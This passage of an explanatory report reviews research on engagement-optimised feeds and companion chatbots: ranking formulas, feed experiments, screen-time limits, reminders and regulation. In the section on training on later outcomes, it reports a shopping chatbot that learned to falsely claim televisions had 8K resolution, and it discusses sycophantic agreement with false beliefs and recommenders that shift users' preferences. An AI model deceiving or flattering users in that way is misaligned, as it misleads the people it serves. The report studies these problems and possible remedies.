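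Studies of older people offer some support. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes 291 older adults who lived alone and had an AI smart speaker. Frequent users were less lonely two months later, but the researchers didn't assign how much anyone used it. In a 12-week study of 50 older people who lived alone and had chronic pain, loneliness fell among those who followed an enhanced routine with a voice assistant twice a day. The comparison group also used a voice assistant, so the study tested the routine more than the technology.

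The combined results of randomised trials are too imprecise to show whether chatbots reduce loneliness. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials with 190 people, though some of the trials may have used robots instead of chatbots. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.67 SD, which would be a large benefit, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 2.57 SD to a rise of 1.23 SD. The trials' results also differed greatly, so their average is a poor guide to how any particular device would affect a lonely person.

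The most encouraging result for younger people comes from a six-week trial, described by De Freitas, of a companion app designed for wellness. College students who received the app became less lonely than those who didn't, reported better emotional and general wellbeing, and felt more connected to their university, whereas displacement predicts they would feel less connected. The comparison group received nothing, so some of the gain may have come from taking part in something new or expecting it to help. The student trial at UBC avoided this problem by giving its comparison group a journal, and the chatbot was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness.

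Companion chatbots may also matter enormously to a few people. In one study of Replika users, 3% said the app had helped keep them from suicide. They can't know what would have happened without it. People who blame self-harm content for their injuries have the same problem, and both kinds of testimony deserve the same weight.

There is better evidence for chatbots that deliver a structured treatment, such as exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, than for companion chatbots. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* finds more randomised trials of these therapeutic chatbots, which show promising but varied short-term reductions in symptoms. Research on companions relies more on interviews and surveys. A therapeutic chatbot teaches someone a technique to use between sessions, so good results from one are weak evidence about the effects of using an open-ended companion every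 night.

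## Changing what the system is trained to maximise

Feeds and chatbots favour whatever raises their score, so a company can change their behaviour by changing what earns a high score. It can add measures other than predicted engagement to a feed's ranking formula, or reward different answers when training a chatbot.

### Ranking by survey answers

A platform can ask users whether a post was worth their time. Most posts never get an answer, so engineers train a model on the answers they have and use it to predict what each user would say about each new post. The prediction then joins the others in the formula:

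score = engagement score + weight × predicted chance of a "worth my time" answer

In the invented example of two posts, the angry post about politics scored 1.15 and the friend's holiday video 0.57. Suppose the model predicts a "worth my time" answer with a chance of 0.3 for the angry post and 0.7 for the video, and the company sets the weight at 2:

angry post: 1.15 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.75

friend's video: 0.57 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.97

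The video now comes first, but the angry post would still be on top if the weight on survey answers were below 1.45. A company could therefore truthfully say that it uses survey answers while giving them too little weight to change much.

The predictions also have to be accurate. A model trained on few answers tends to predict something close to the average for every post. If it predicted 0.4 and 0.6 in the example, the angry post would again score higher, by 1.95 to 1.77.

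The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 10,000 people see the angry post and 3,000 of them find it worthwhile. If 2% of those 3,000 answer the survey, but only 0.5% of the other 7,000 do, the company receives 60 favourable answers and 35 unfavourable ones. The post then appears worthwhile to 63% of viewers instead of 30%. Engineers can correct for differences they record, such as age or hours of use, but not for differences in people's willingness to answer.

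Even a system that perfectly predicted what people say they want would reproduce the limits of those preferences. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed became calmer but included fewer tweets from the other political side.

### Ranking by long-term value

Another approach keeps behaviour as the measure but looks further ahead. A common formula adds up the expected rewards over many days and counts later days for less:

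long-term value = reward today + γ × reward tomorrow + γ² × reward the day after + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. Take γ = 0.9, let the reward be minutes of use, and compare three invented feeds:

| Feed | Minutes today | Change each day | Long-term value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 10 | −10% | 53 |
| Steady | 7 | None | 70 |
| Habit-forming | 7 | +2% | 85 |

Over the longer term, the clickbait feed ranks last but the habit-forming feed ranks first. The formula counts growing use the same way whether the feed is becoming more useful or the user is finding it harder to stop. Denton and colleagues point out that platforms which adopted long-term value have mostly defined it as retention or sustained engagement, which may not reduce compulsive use and may even increase it. A longer horizon also increases the reward the system can earn by changing its users' preferences.

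A company could train its system to maximise a measure of wellbeing instead of minutes of use, but wellbeing data arrives slowly. Someone who sees 300 posts a day and fills in one questionnaire a month gives a single answer for about 9,000 posts, and that answer also depends on their job, health and family. To learn how ranking affects wellbeing, the company would have to keep large groups on different rankings for months.

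A platform may also lose money in the short term, because it shows fewer adverts when people leave its feed sooner. Any gain from more contented users may take years to appear. The loss isn't inevitable, since some of the alternative rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge increased time on X.

### Bridging and the accuracy of beliefs

Bridging-based ranking looks for approval from people who usually disagree. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* suggested in 2023 that platforms for political discussion could prioritise content popular on both sides, to make moderate voices and existing agreement more visible. Designers can turn this into a score in several ways. A simple one is to multiply:

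bridging score = predicted approval on one side × predicted approval on the other

A post that 90% of one side and 10% of the other would approve of scores 0.09. A post that half of each side would approve of scores 0.25, although average approval is 50% in both cases. The formula favours posts that both sides approve of, whether or not they are true or benefit the reader, so a picture of a puppy would score far higher than an accurate report that one party disliked.

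Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen tested bridging in an experiment with about 1,500 people, described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*. Nearly 500 people first reacted to short posts arguing about political and social topics. The researchers used those reactions to build feeds for about 1,000 others, who stated their beliefs before and after reading. Some feeds favoured engagement, some favoured approval across groups, and others used "intelligence-based" ranking, which promotes posts likely to change people's beliefs so that the group becomes more accurate.

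People found high-engagement posts interesting, insightful and of high quality, but these posts tended to make their beliefs more polarised and less accurate. Of the two alternatives, bridging increased consensus and intelligence-based ranking increased accuracy, but each did so only on some topics.

The finding about engagement also suggests a problem with survey-based ranking. If readers find a misleading post insightful, they will probably say it was worth their time, and survey-based ranking would then promote it, just as ranking by engagement does. The experiment used a miniature platform and simple algorithms, so it can't show how large any of these effects would be on a real platform.

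### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds for its users, so researchers can control the whole ranking without a browser extension. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used the site. For eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, each person had either an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a new design called "diversified extremity".

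The new feed also predicted engagement, but it lowered political posts that were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, and raised constructive ones. It also lowered posts by anyone who had posted more than five times that day, which only about 1% of users do. In a pilot before the experiment, the researchers used this formula, without the adjustment for frequent posters:

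score = ln(likes) × (0.965 × T + 1.02 × C) ÷ (T + C)

T is the estimated probability that a post is toxic, and C is the estimated probability that it is constructive. A purely toxic post keeps 96.5% of its original score, while a purely constructive post's score rises to 102%. Because the formula uses the logarithm of likes, this small difference means a toxic post would need about 1,480 likes to match a constructive post with 1,000. In simulated feeds of 250 posts, the formula reduced the toxic share from 4.3% to 2.8%, a difference of only a few posts.

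During the experiment, the engagement-based feed showed people roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. For political posts alone, Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% increase after the election. The diversified feed showed less toxic and outraged content than the engagement-based one.

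Kellogg Insight attributes this to reducing the reach of the most prolific accounts and says the algorithm didn't moderate content. But the scoring rule penalised toxic political posts directly, so the experiment can't show that limiting those accounts alone would be enough.

The diversified feed also contained slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement-based feed, although the researchers had designed it to promote them. Prolific users wrote more of both the constructive and the toxic posts, and the rule pushed down both kinds. The software that labelled posts also counted some expressions of outrage as constructive, which made the engagement-based feed look more constructive than it was.

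The feeds changed what people believed about each other. Compared with users of the chronological feed, users of the engagement-based feed thought their own side disliked the other party more. They also thought other people found toxic political posts less acceptable, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, and so underestimated how acceptable others found them. Brady suggests that they had seen toxic posts start fights and concluded that most people disapproved. Before the election, users of the diversified feed gave more accurate ratings, 3.4 points higher than those from users of the engagement-based feed.

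After the election, people with the diversified feed also enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether a company would lose business. The researchers required everyone to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so participants couldn't stop using a dull feed as ordinary users can. About a fifth of those who started didn't finish, and the dropout rate didn't differ significantly between the feeds. Bluesky's users also lean left. Enjoying a website is a much narrower outcome than being happier.

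### The case for training chatbots on later outcomes

Chatbot developers face a similar choice of what to measure. Denton and colleagues use the term "alignment myopia" for training on in-the-moment ratings that miss slower harms. They trace such harms in thinking, relationships, emotions, and a person's sense of identity and control. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI made them more productive at first, then gradually eroded their expertise.

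Replacing human ratings with written principles doesn't solve this, they argue, because developers still mostly apply the principles to one answer at a time.

The argument is convincing about what ratings miss, but it doesn't show how much harm results. Denton and colleagues review other people's research and propose an agenda, and trials of chatbots so far have found mostly small average effects over a few weeks. Ratings also miss slow benefits, such as the confidence someone gains by rehearsing a difficult conversation.

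To train a chatbot on its long-term effects, developers would have to follow users for months, work out which of the chatbot's behaviours had changed their lives, and turn the answer into a score. Diary studies and repeated surveys can follow users for that long, but only in limited numbers. Identifying which behaviours mattered is harder, because users' lives change for many other reasons. Results also tend to arrive after developers have finished training the model.

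Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest signals that developers could use, which vary widely in cost. They imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot about a love interest's ambiguous behaviour. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeated for weeks it can keep the person from facing the truth, even though each reply would still earn a good rating.

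The option that takes the least work is to score single replies for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or see another person's perspective. Researchers would still need to check that these features lead to better outcomes. It takes more work to build a model that predicts the chance of a good outcome from an unfinished conversation. Developers can then reward each reply for the change in that prediction. If a frank reply raises the predicted chance from 0.40 to 0.50, its reward is 0.10, while a soothing reply that lowers the chance to 0.35 gets a reward of -0.05. The option that takes the most work is to collect the real outcomes of whole conversations and train the chatbot to favour the kind that people didn't regret.

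### Penalising agreement

Developers can target sycophancy without waiting to see how it affects users. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the chatbot more sycophantic, so that the rest of its behaviour changes as little as possible.

In the Great Wall example, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the agreeable answer's advantage, so the chance of agreement would stay at 50% however strong the training was.

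But 50% is still a poor result. The penalty keeps preference training from increasing sycophancy but doesn't reduce what was there before, and Yang and colleagues found that the models they tested were nearly as sycophantic before preference training as after it. Developers also need to know when the user is wrong, which is feasible for facts about the Great Wall but much harder for a quarrel between partners.

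### Showing raters what happens next

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed when the rating takes place. They trained small chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see all of a product's features. With ordinary training on immediate ratings, a chatbot learned to claim that televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted when none did, which pleased the customer until the television arrived.

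In the new method, a second language model plays the customer, decides what to buy, and simulates finding out whether the product meets the customer's needs. It rates the chatbot only after this. Even if the simulation is imperfect, the chatbot can't earn a better rating by raising false hopes, as long as the simulation draws on the product's real features and not on the chatbot's description.

The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people, who made imaginary purchases and rated the service before and after learning whether the product was suitable.

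| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a company that collected only thumbs-up ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

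The improvement carried over only slightly to sycophancy in general. On a separate test where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained on hindsight 0.667. Shopping is also an unusually easy case, because it is simple to check whether a television has 8K resolution. Nobody has a comparably reliable way to simulate whether a year of comforting conversations will lead someone to lose a friend.

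### Asking again after a delay

Developers could instead ask users for feedback after the real consequences have appeared. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces BITE, a browser extension that does this. It asks people to rate a chatbot's answer straight away. When it detects a related email, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel, it shows the original answer again and asks for a new rating.

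Eight people used BITE for two weeks and gave both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart. Trust in the answer fell in 32 cases and rose in 8. Ratings of clarity fell in 29 and never rose. One participant confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

The trial is much too small to show how often people change their minds. The researchers tested five qualities, and only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). If the tests were independent and nothing had really changed, there would still be about a 23% chance of at least one significant result. Being asked repeatedly also affected the answers. One participant said the surveys had made her more aware of the chatbot's flattery.

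The researchers only collected the ratings and didn't train a model on them. Training on them would raise a privacy problem, because the system would need information about a person's life to detect when the consequences have arrived. BITE keeps browsing records on the user's computer and asks permission before sharing records from a particular period. Anderson and colleagues likewise want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little data as possible, and point out that companies already train on engagement data with little outside scrutiny.

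### Penalising changes in what people want

Later ratings can mislead if the system has changed the person who gives them. In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues propose a penalty for this:

penalty = sum over items shown of (value to the user now − value to the user without the system's influence)

In the earlier example, the viewer's taste for true-crime videos rises from 0.2 to 0.83 after the recommender steadily pushes them for 30 days. If each number is also the value of one more such video, and the taste would otherwise have stayed at 0.2, the penalty for showing it is 0.63. Subtracting this from 0.83 leaves 0.2, so the recommender isn't rewarded for the increase it caused.

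In a simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement did 35% worse on the researchers' measure of unwanted change than one that considered only the next choice. The next-choice recommender did 40% worse than one trained with the penalty, which still produced engagement.

It is hard to know what the user would have wanted otherwise. Carroll and colleagues suggest comparing against either the person's initial preferences or an estimate of how they would have changed if the recommendations had been random. Both baselines penalise good changes along with bad ones. A student who came to love chemistry through recommended videos would count against the system, just as someone who came to believe a conspiracy theory would. The researchers accept this for the sake of caution. Their results come from simulated users, and applying the idea to a chatbot would require a model of how conversation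 changes people.

### Who decides what is good for users

One objection to all these methods is that a company training for wellbeing must decide what wellbeing is. People and cultures disagree about how much solitude, ambition or religious devotion belongs in a good life. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could press one company's answer on all of them, and its pushback could become coercive even if the company means well.

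One reply is that companies impose values however they train a system, not only when they train it for wellbeing. Training on thumbs-up ratings already favours what users want now over what they will want later, and companies don't disclose this. Denton and colleagues therefore ask developers to state whose welfare they are pursuing, over what period and according to which values. Companies that can't avoid choosing values may still choose bad ones.

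Anderson and colleagues would leave the decision with the user. They want companies to offer at least one widely available wellbeing mode alongside the ordinary chatbot. Users could ask for a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain any disagreement in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or switch it off. They concede that labels and default settings would still steer people, and want outsiders to audit both.

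Making use voluntary largely answers the objection for adults, but it also limits the benefit. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose among three styles of chatbot, more than half picked the sycophantic one. People who rely most on reassurance may be the least likely to ask for a coach.

Developers could also train systems on people's own later judgements, such as whether they regret a decision, instead of a company's list of what is good for them. This works well when someone has bought something because of a misleading television advert, since the buyer learns the facts but still wants the same things. It works less well when the system has changed what the person wants, because someone then has to decide whether the earlier or later wishes should count.

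## Reminders, time limits and user control of the feed

A company can also leave its ranking formula or chatbot training unchanged and give users reminders to stop, time limits or settings that change what they see. The system still favours whatever holds people's attention, though, and in one large experiment a reminder to go to sleep was followed by more use at night.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

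*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities told viewers in short videos, as if speaking to a friend, that it was late and time to sleep. The platform made a randomly chosen 10% of its users more likely to see these videos. The researchers, Luo, Yao and Zhang, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

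The reminders were ordinary items in the feed and had to compete with every other video for a place. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform helped them by raising their scores:

score of a reminder = usual predicted score + bonus

The bonus ended for each user as soon as one reminder appeared, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos the average user receives in a day. During the campaign, 18.5% of the chosen users had a reminder in their feed, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

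Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, averaged across all the chosen users, most of whom never received a reminder. Among people who received one because of the bonus, the researchers estimated that late-night use rose by 93%. That percentage is relative to an average that includes the third of users who never opened the app at those hours, so the rise relative to these recipients' own usual use was probably smaller.

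The effect outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

The researchers' explanation is that the platform lacked data on some people's tastes. If the recommender underestimates someone's interest in celebrities, it rarely shows them any, so the person has few chances to react and the estimate stays wrong. The bonus put a celebrity in the feed anyway. When people watched, the platform recorded new evidence of their tastes, and later updates moved their feeds towards related videos. On this account, the information from the campaign made the feed harder to leave.

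For eight weeks after the campaign, the chosen users' feeds contained relatively more videos about games, anime and sport, and fewer about books and cars. The categories that gained tended to be ones already common in celebrity fans' feeds. Novelty could explain extra viewing for a night or a week, but it doesn't easily explain these changes in the rest of the feed. Live streams, which the ranking change didn't cover, gained no viewing time.

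This is reasonable evidence that the recommender adapted, but some details fit less well. The changes were small, with games rising from 3.9% of the feed to about 4.1%, and celebrity videos gained less than games. People may also watch more games and anime at night, in which case later bedtimes would change the mix without the recommender detecting any new tastes. The researchers report the largest shifts among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, as their theory predicts, but the differences between these groups were small enough to be due to chance.

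A third group that saw the same celebrities talking about something else would have helped separate the explanations. The experiment measured only use, not sleep. Still, it shows that a company can't judge a reminder's effect from its message, and that a one-night test would have missed much of the effect. A reminder outside the feed avoids part of the problem, because the platform needn't treat a response to it as evidence of what the user likes to watch.

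### Interrupting the scroll

Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, tested three interruptions added on top of the feed. For seven days, 104 people in the US and UK used an Android app that detected continuous scrolling on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. After 15 minutes, the app randomly chose one of the three. One was a pop-up that suggested taking a break, which users could dismiss with a tap. The other two grew stronger over three and a half minutes. In one, dark spots slowly covered the screen, and in the other, the phone vibrated harder and more often.

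| Interruption | Median time until people stopped | Average rating (0 to 1) | Ratings fell among people who took longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 7 seconds | 0.48 | 62 seconds |
| Vibration | 28 seconds | 0.42 | 66 seconds |
| Dark spots | 56 seconds | 0.39 | 163 seconds |

The rating combined usefulness, satisfaction, sense of control, fit with the person's goals and lack of resentment. Meinhardt and colleagues describe a trade-off between stopping people quickly and giving them an experience they like, but on average the pop-up stopped people soonest and was also rated highest. People who ignored it for about a minute, however, no longer rated it highly. People with low self-control stopped sooner with the pop-up than with the vibration, while the type of reminder made little difference for those with high self-control.

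The study doesn't show how many minutes any of the interruptions saved. Everyone received one after 15 minutes, so there is no record of how soon people would have stopped without one. Participants also earned £0.50 for each questionnaire, which appeared only after they stopped, so they had a reason to stop and perhaps to start again. About 14% of the next long sessions began within five minutes, although the median break was 3.4 hours. A week is also too short to show whether people learn to dismiss a pop-up without reading it.

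### Time limits that people don't keep

In 2018, Melissa Hunt and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania asked students to limit Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram to ten minutes each per day. Loneliness fell, and so did depressive symptoms among students who had many at the start. Andrea Howard of Carleton University and her students tried to repeat these results in four experiments, published in *Clinical Psychological Science*. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes the experiments.

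The first three experiments included 644 iPhone users under 30, who averaged nearly three hours of social media a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to carry on as usual or to cut down for three weeks, generally to 30 minutes a day, and checked their use with phone screenshots. Depression, anxiety, loneliness and life satisfaction improved no more among those assigned to cut down than among the others.

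Few people kept to the limit. Of the 346 people with a limit who provided later data, only 10% stayed under 30 minutes in at least one week, and fewer than 5% did so in two. In the fourth experiment, with 229 people, the researchers raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders. More than half of those with the limit did not keep to it on any of the 21 days, and only two people kept to it every day. Wellbeing again didn't differ between the groups.

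When few people comply, the intent-to-treat effect is a poor guide to what compliance would do. If the cap improves wellbeing by 0.3 SD for the 10% who keep it and does nothing for the rest, the measured effect would be 0.03 SD. A trial with 644 people in two equal groups has a margin of error of about 0.15 SD, so the researchers would almost certainly miss it. Dividing the result by 10% to estimate the effect on compliers doesn't help, because it also multiplies the margin of error by ten, to 1.5 SD. An estimate that imprecise can't rule out either a large benefit or a large harm.

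The trials are much more informative about the effect of *asking* young adults to cut down. Howard says there is no reason to expect people to cut down or feel better when they aren't especially motivated to change.

Other trials have had more positive results. *Limiting Social Media Use Boosts Mental Health* (Neuroscience News) describes a two-week experiment with 230 college students, in which those who limited themselves to 30 minutes a day with automated reminders felt less anxious, depressed and lonely. Even those who sometimes went over the limit benefited. *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a one-hour limit reduced loneliness among young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety. People in distress may have more to gain from a limit or more reason to keep it, but participants in all these trials also knew they were meant to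 be cutting back, which may have affected the results.

Reviewers of this research disagree as well. One meta-analysis of 27 experiments found that changing people's social media use had no significant effect on mental health. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed it in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* and reached the opposite conclusion. They objected that the original hadn't considered how the intervention's length might matter.

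For teenagers, whether a limit lasts may depend on other people's habits. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) covers pilots with people aged 13 to 17 in the UK, including one that allowed 15 minutes a day. According to the UK government's *Social media restriction pilots*, participants reported better sleep, mood and concentration, and the changes seemed more likely to last when a restriction came with practical guidance and applied to a whole group. These self-reports can't show how large the benefits were, but the group finding makes sense because a teenager who leaves a group chat while friends stay in it misses what they say.

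### Temptation and habit

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) got people to accept limits by letting them choose their own. They also modelled why someone might want a limit, defining addiction as a combination of habit and poor self-control.

Habit means that using an app now makes a person want it more later:

habit next period = ρ × (habit now + use now)

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much carries over. Poor self-control means that people use more than they would have chosen beforehand. In the model, a person planning next week's use weighs its real benefits and drawbacks, but when the week arrives, each minute is more tempting by an amount γ. If γ = 0, the person sticks to the plan. People who know their γ is high may want a tool that stops them from using more than they planned.

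In spring 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 US adults and installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They then tested the two parts of the model separately.

To test for habit, they paid a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day lower over the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower over the three weeks after that. Without habit, use should have returned to its usual level immediately. But the remaining effect was shrinking by about a third every three weeks, so a short break seems to weaken a habit only temporarily.

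To test for self-control, the experiment let another randomly chosen group set a daily limit for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, so people couldn't raise a limit on impulse. When time ran out, some could extend it at once, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, yet 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which is hard to explain unless they expected to need it.

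The researchers treat the 22 minutes as a cautious estimate of what temptation adds directly. Habit then enlarges it, because extra use today raises tomorrow's demand. Suppose each extra minute of regular use leads to another 0.54 minutes through habit, and those minutes feed the habit in turn:

22 × (1 + 0.54 + 0.54² + …) = 22 ÷ (1 − 0.54) ≈ 48 minutes a day

The 0.54 figure is a simplification that gives the same result as the full model. Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use these apps 48 minutes less a day, or 31% less, if they had no self-control problems.

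That figure is less certain than the 22 minutes. It depends on assumptions about how demand responds to habit, and it comes from volunteers at the start of the pandemic. It also varies greatly between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A uniform cap would therefore be pointless for some people and far too generous for others.

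Using the apps less improved wellbeing only slightly. The payments raised it by 0.09 standard deviations. The limits raised it by 0.04, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The gain from the payments came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety didn't change significantly.

These limits probably worked better than the 30-minute caps because people chose them and software enforced them. They also required a much smaller reduction in use. Someone who spends three hours a day on social media has to cut more than 80% of that time to reach 30 minutes. Participants also had guidance in the surveys on setting their limits, and Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature alone would have had a smaller effect.

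Most phones offer time limits, but Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing generally let people override them immediately. Princeton students who experimented on themselves found that Apple's version notified them when their time was up but didn't stop them, according to the CITP Blog's *Our class spent 10-days self-experimenting with social media use*. Few people use such tools. Only 5% of those who answered the first survey in the *Digital Addiction* experiment already had an app to limit their phone use, and the 2026 brief attributes the low use of built-in limits partly to companies hiding them in menus.

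A short delay may be a good compromise between a limit that people can't escape and one they can ignore, because it lets someone who really needs the app continue. The right length depends on how fast temptation fades. Bao estimates that temptation lasts 11 minutes on average for one-minute dramas. If the same were true here, a two-minute wait would often be too short and a 20-minute wait usually long enough. Allcott and colleagues randomised the delay and are analysing the results in separate work.

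### Choosing what the feed shows

Many people would rather change what they see in their feed than limit how long they scroll. The bluntest way to do this is to switch personalisation off, which large platforms must allow in the EU. TikTok's "For You" feed then shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide, according to Digital Watch's *TikTok adapts to EU regulations*. Earlier experiments suggest that people with such a feed spend less time on TikTok and feel more in control, but enjoy it less.

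The setting that turns off personalised recommendations has to be easy to find and has to stay on. Sitra's *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*, a guide from a Finnish public fund, gives LinkedIn five out of five because users can switch feeds either for one visit or permanently. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights group, complained with three other organisations that Meta makes the alternative feeds on Facebook and Instagram hard to find and doesn't let users make them the default. Without a lasting setting, people who want the calmer feed have to resist temptation on every visit instead of deciding once.

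Public data on how many people use these options is scarce. In the 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, about a quarter of participants already used the chronological feed. They were paid volunteers on one platform, so the share may be quite different elsewhere, particularly where the option is hidden in a menu.

People can also keep a personalised feed but reject topics they don't want. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used controlled accounts to test how well TikTok responds to this. Marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective way to reject a topic directly, but the button is unintuitively placed. Once the accounts stopped rejecting the topic, it came to dominate many of their feeds again. A user who wants to avoid diet videos may therefore have to keep marking them "Not Interested", which means seeing more of them.

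Language models allow users to give fuller instructions. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, describe a system developed at Princeton that builds a feed on Bluesky from a description in ordinary words, such as "new research on quantum computing". It works in four steps:

1. A language model turns the description into a list of possible sources and rules about what to include or leave out, which the user can edit.
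2. The system collects posts from those accounts, feeds, hashtags and searches.
3. A language model scores each post from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the user's wishes, and the system drops those that score 0.
4. The system ranks the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, with weights that depend on the style the user picks.

The last step gives each post points for its position on three lists, ranked by relevance, recency and popularity, and adds them up using the weights. Suppose one post is more relevant and another is newer and more popular, and that first place on a list earns one point and second place earns none. With example weights of 0.6 for relevance and 0.2 for each of the others, the more relevant post wins by 0.6 to 0.4. With equal weights, it loses by one third to two thirds. Likes and reposts still count towards popularity, but the user decides how much popularity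 affects the ranking.

Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried the system for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Many wanted to avoid certain content. One asked for his usual timeline "without any US mention", and another for no "outrage-farming content". Several liked being able to reply to a post or linger on it without worrying that they would get more like it. Seven people checked a sample of posts against users' instructions and judged that 70% were relevant, 16% were irrelevant and 7% should have been excluded.

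The main drawback was effort. El Malki and colleagues found that some participants enjoyed designing a feed, while others struggled to describe what they wanted. If even motivated academics find this tiring, most people will probably stay with a feed that requires no effort. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure time use or wellbeing, so it shows that people can steer a feed this way but not that doing so makes them better off.

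A feed that follows instructions faithfully will also follow narrow ones. One participant asked for "trustworthy, respectable, and neutral" sources but no conservative outlets.

### Break reminders and distress alerts in chatbots

Chatbot companies have borrowed several of these ideas. OpenAI added break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025 and parental controls the following month. A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can block use during certain hours, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.

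A break reminder in a chatbot works much like the pop-up in the scrolling study, and has the same weakness if one tap dismisses it. Unlike a feed, a conversation has natural stopping points, such as a finished task, so a well-timed reminder might interrupt less. On a companion app, though, the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues studied may weaken the reminder's effect.

The sleep campaign suggests another risk. A company that tests several reminders and keeps the one users rate best, or the one after which they most often return, may end up with the reminder that is easiest to ignore. Keeping the reminder separate from the ratings used in training would reduce this risk.

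Parental controls suit children better than voluntary limits, because a teenager may see no reason to set a limit. However, a teenager can avoid the controls by opening another account or using a different chatbot. The controls also depend on parents knowing about them, which is a serious drawback because few adults use the limits on their own phones.

Because acute distress is rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alerts. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves acute distress, and a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would raise 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve would be right. These numbers are invented, but any detector for a rare problem can have the same difficulty.

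The harm from a false alert depends on what it triggers. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but alerting a parent or ending the conversation can do a great deal, since a teenager who has been reported once may never confide in the chatbot again, or may move to one with no safeguards. To learn whether the feature helps, researchers would have to compare randomly chosen users with and without it, and find out how many went on to talk to someone who could help. They can't learn this by counting how often a chatbot gives an approved reply.

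## Laws on addictive feeds and companion chatbots

Reminders, limits and settings mostly help people who look for them and keep them on, so legislators have started to regulate the services themselves. The main laws already enacted are:

| Law | Who must comply | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms, with extra duties for the largest | European Commission, for the largest | In force |
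| Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act | Online services, except low-risk ones | The eSafety regulator and the courts | Passed in November, starts in a year |
| California's SB 976 | Services with personalised feeds for minors | State attorney general | A judge allowed enforcement in August; the companies want an appeals court to block it |
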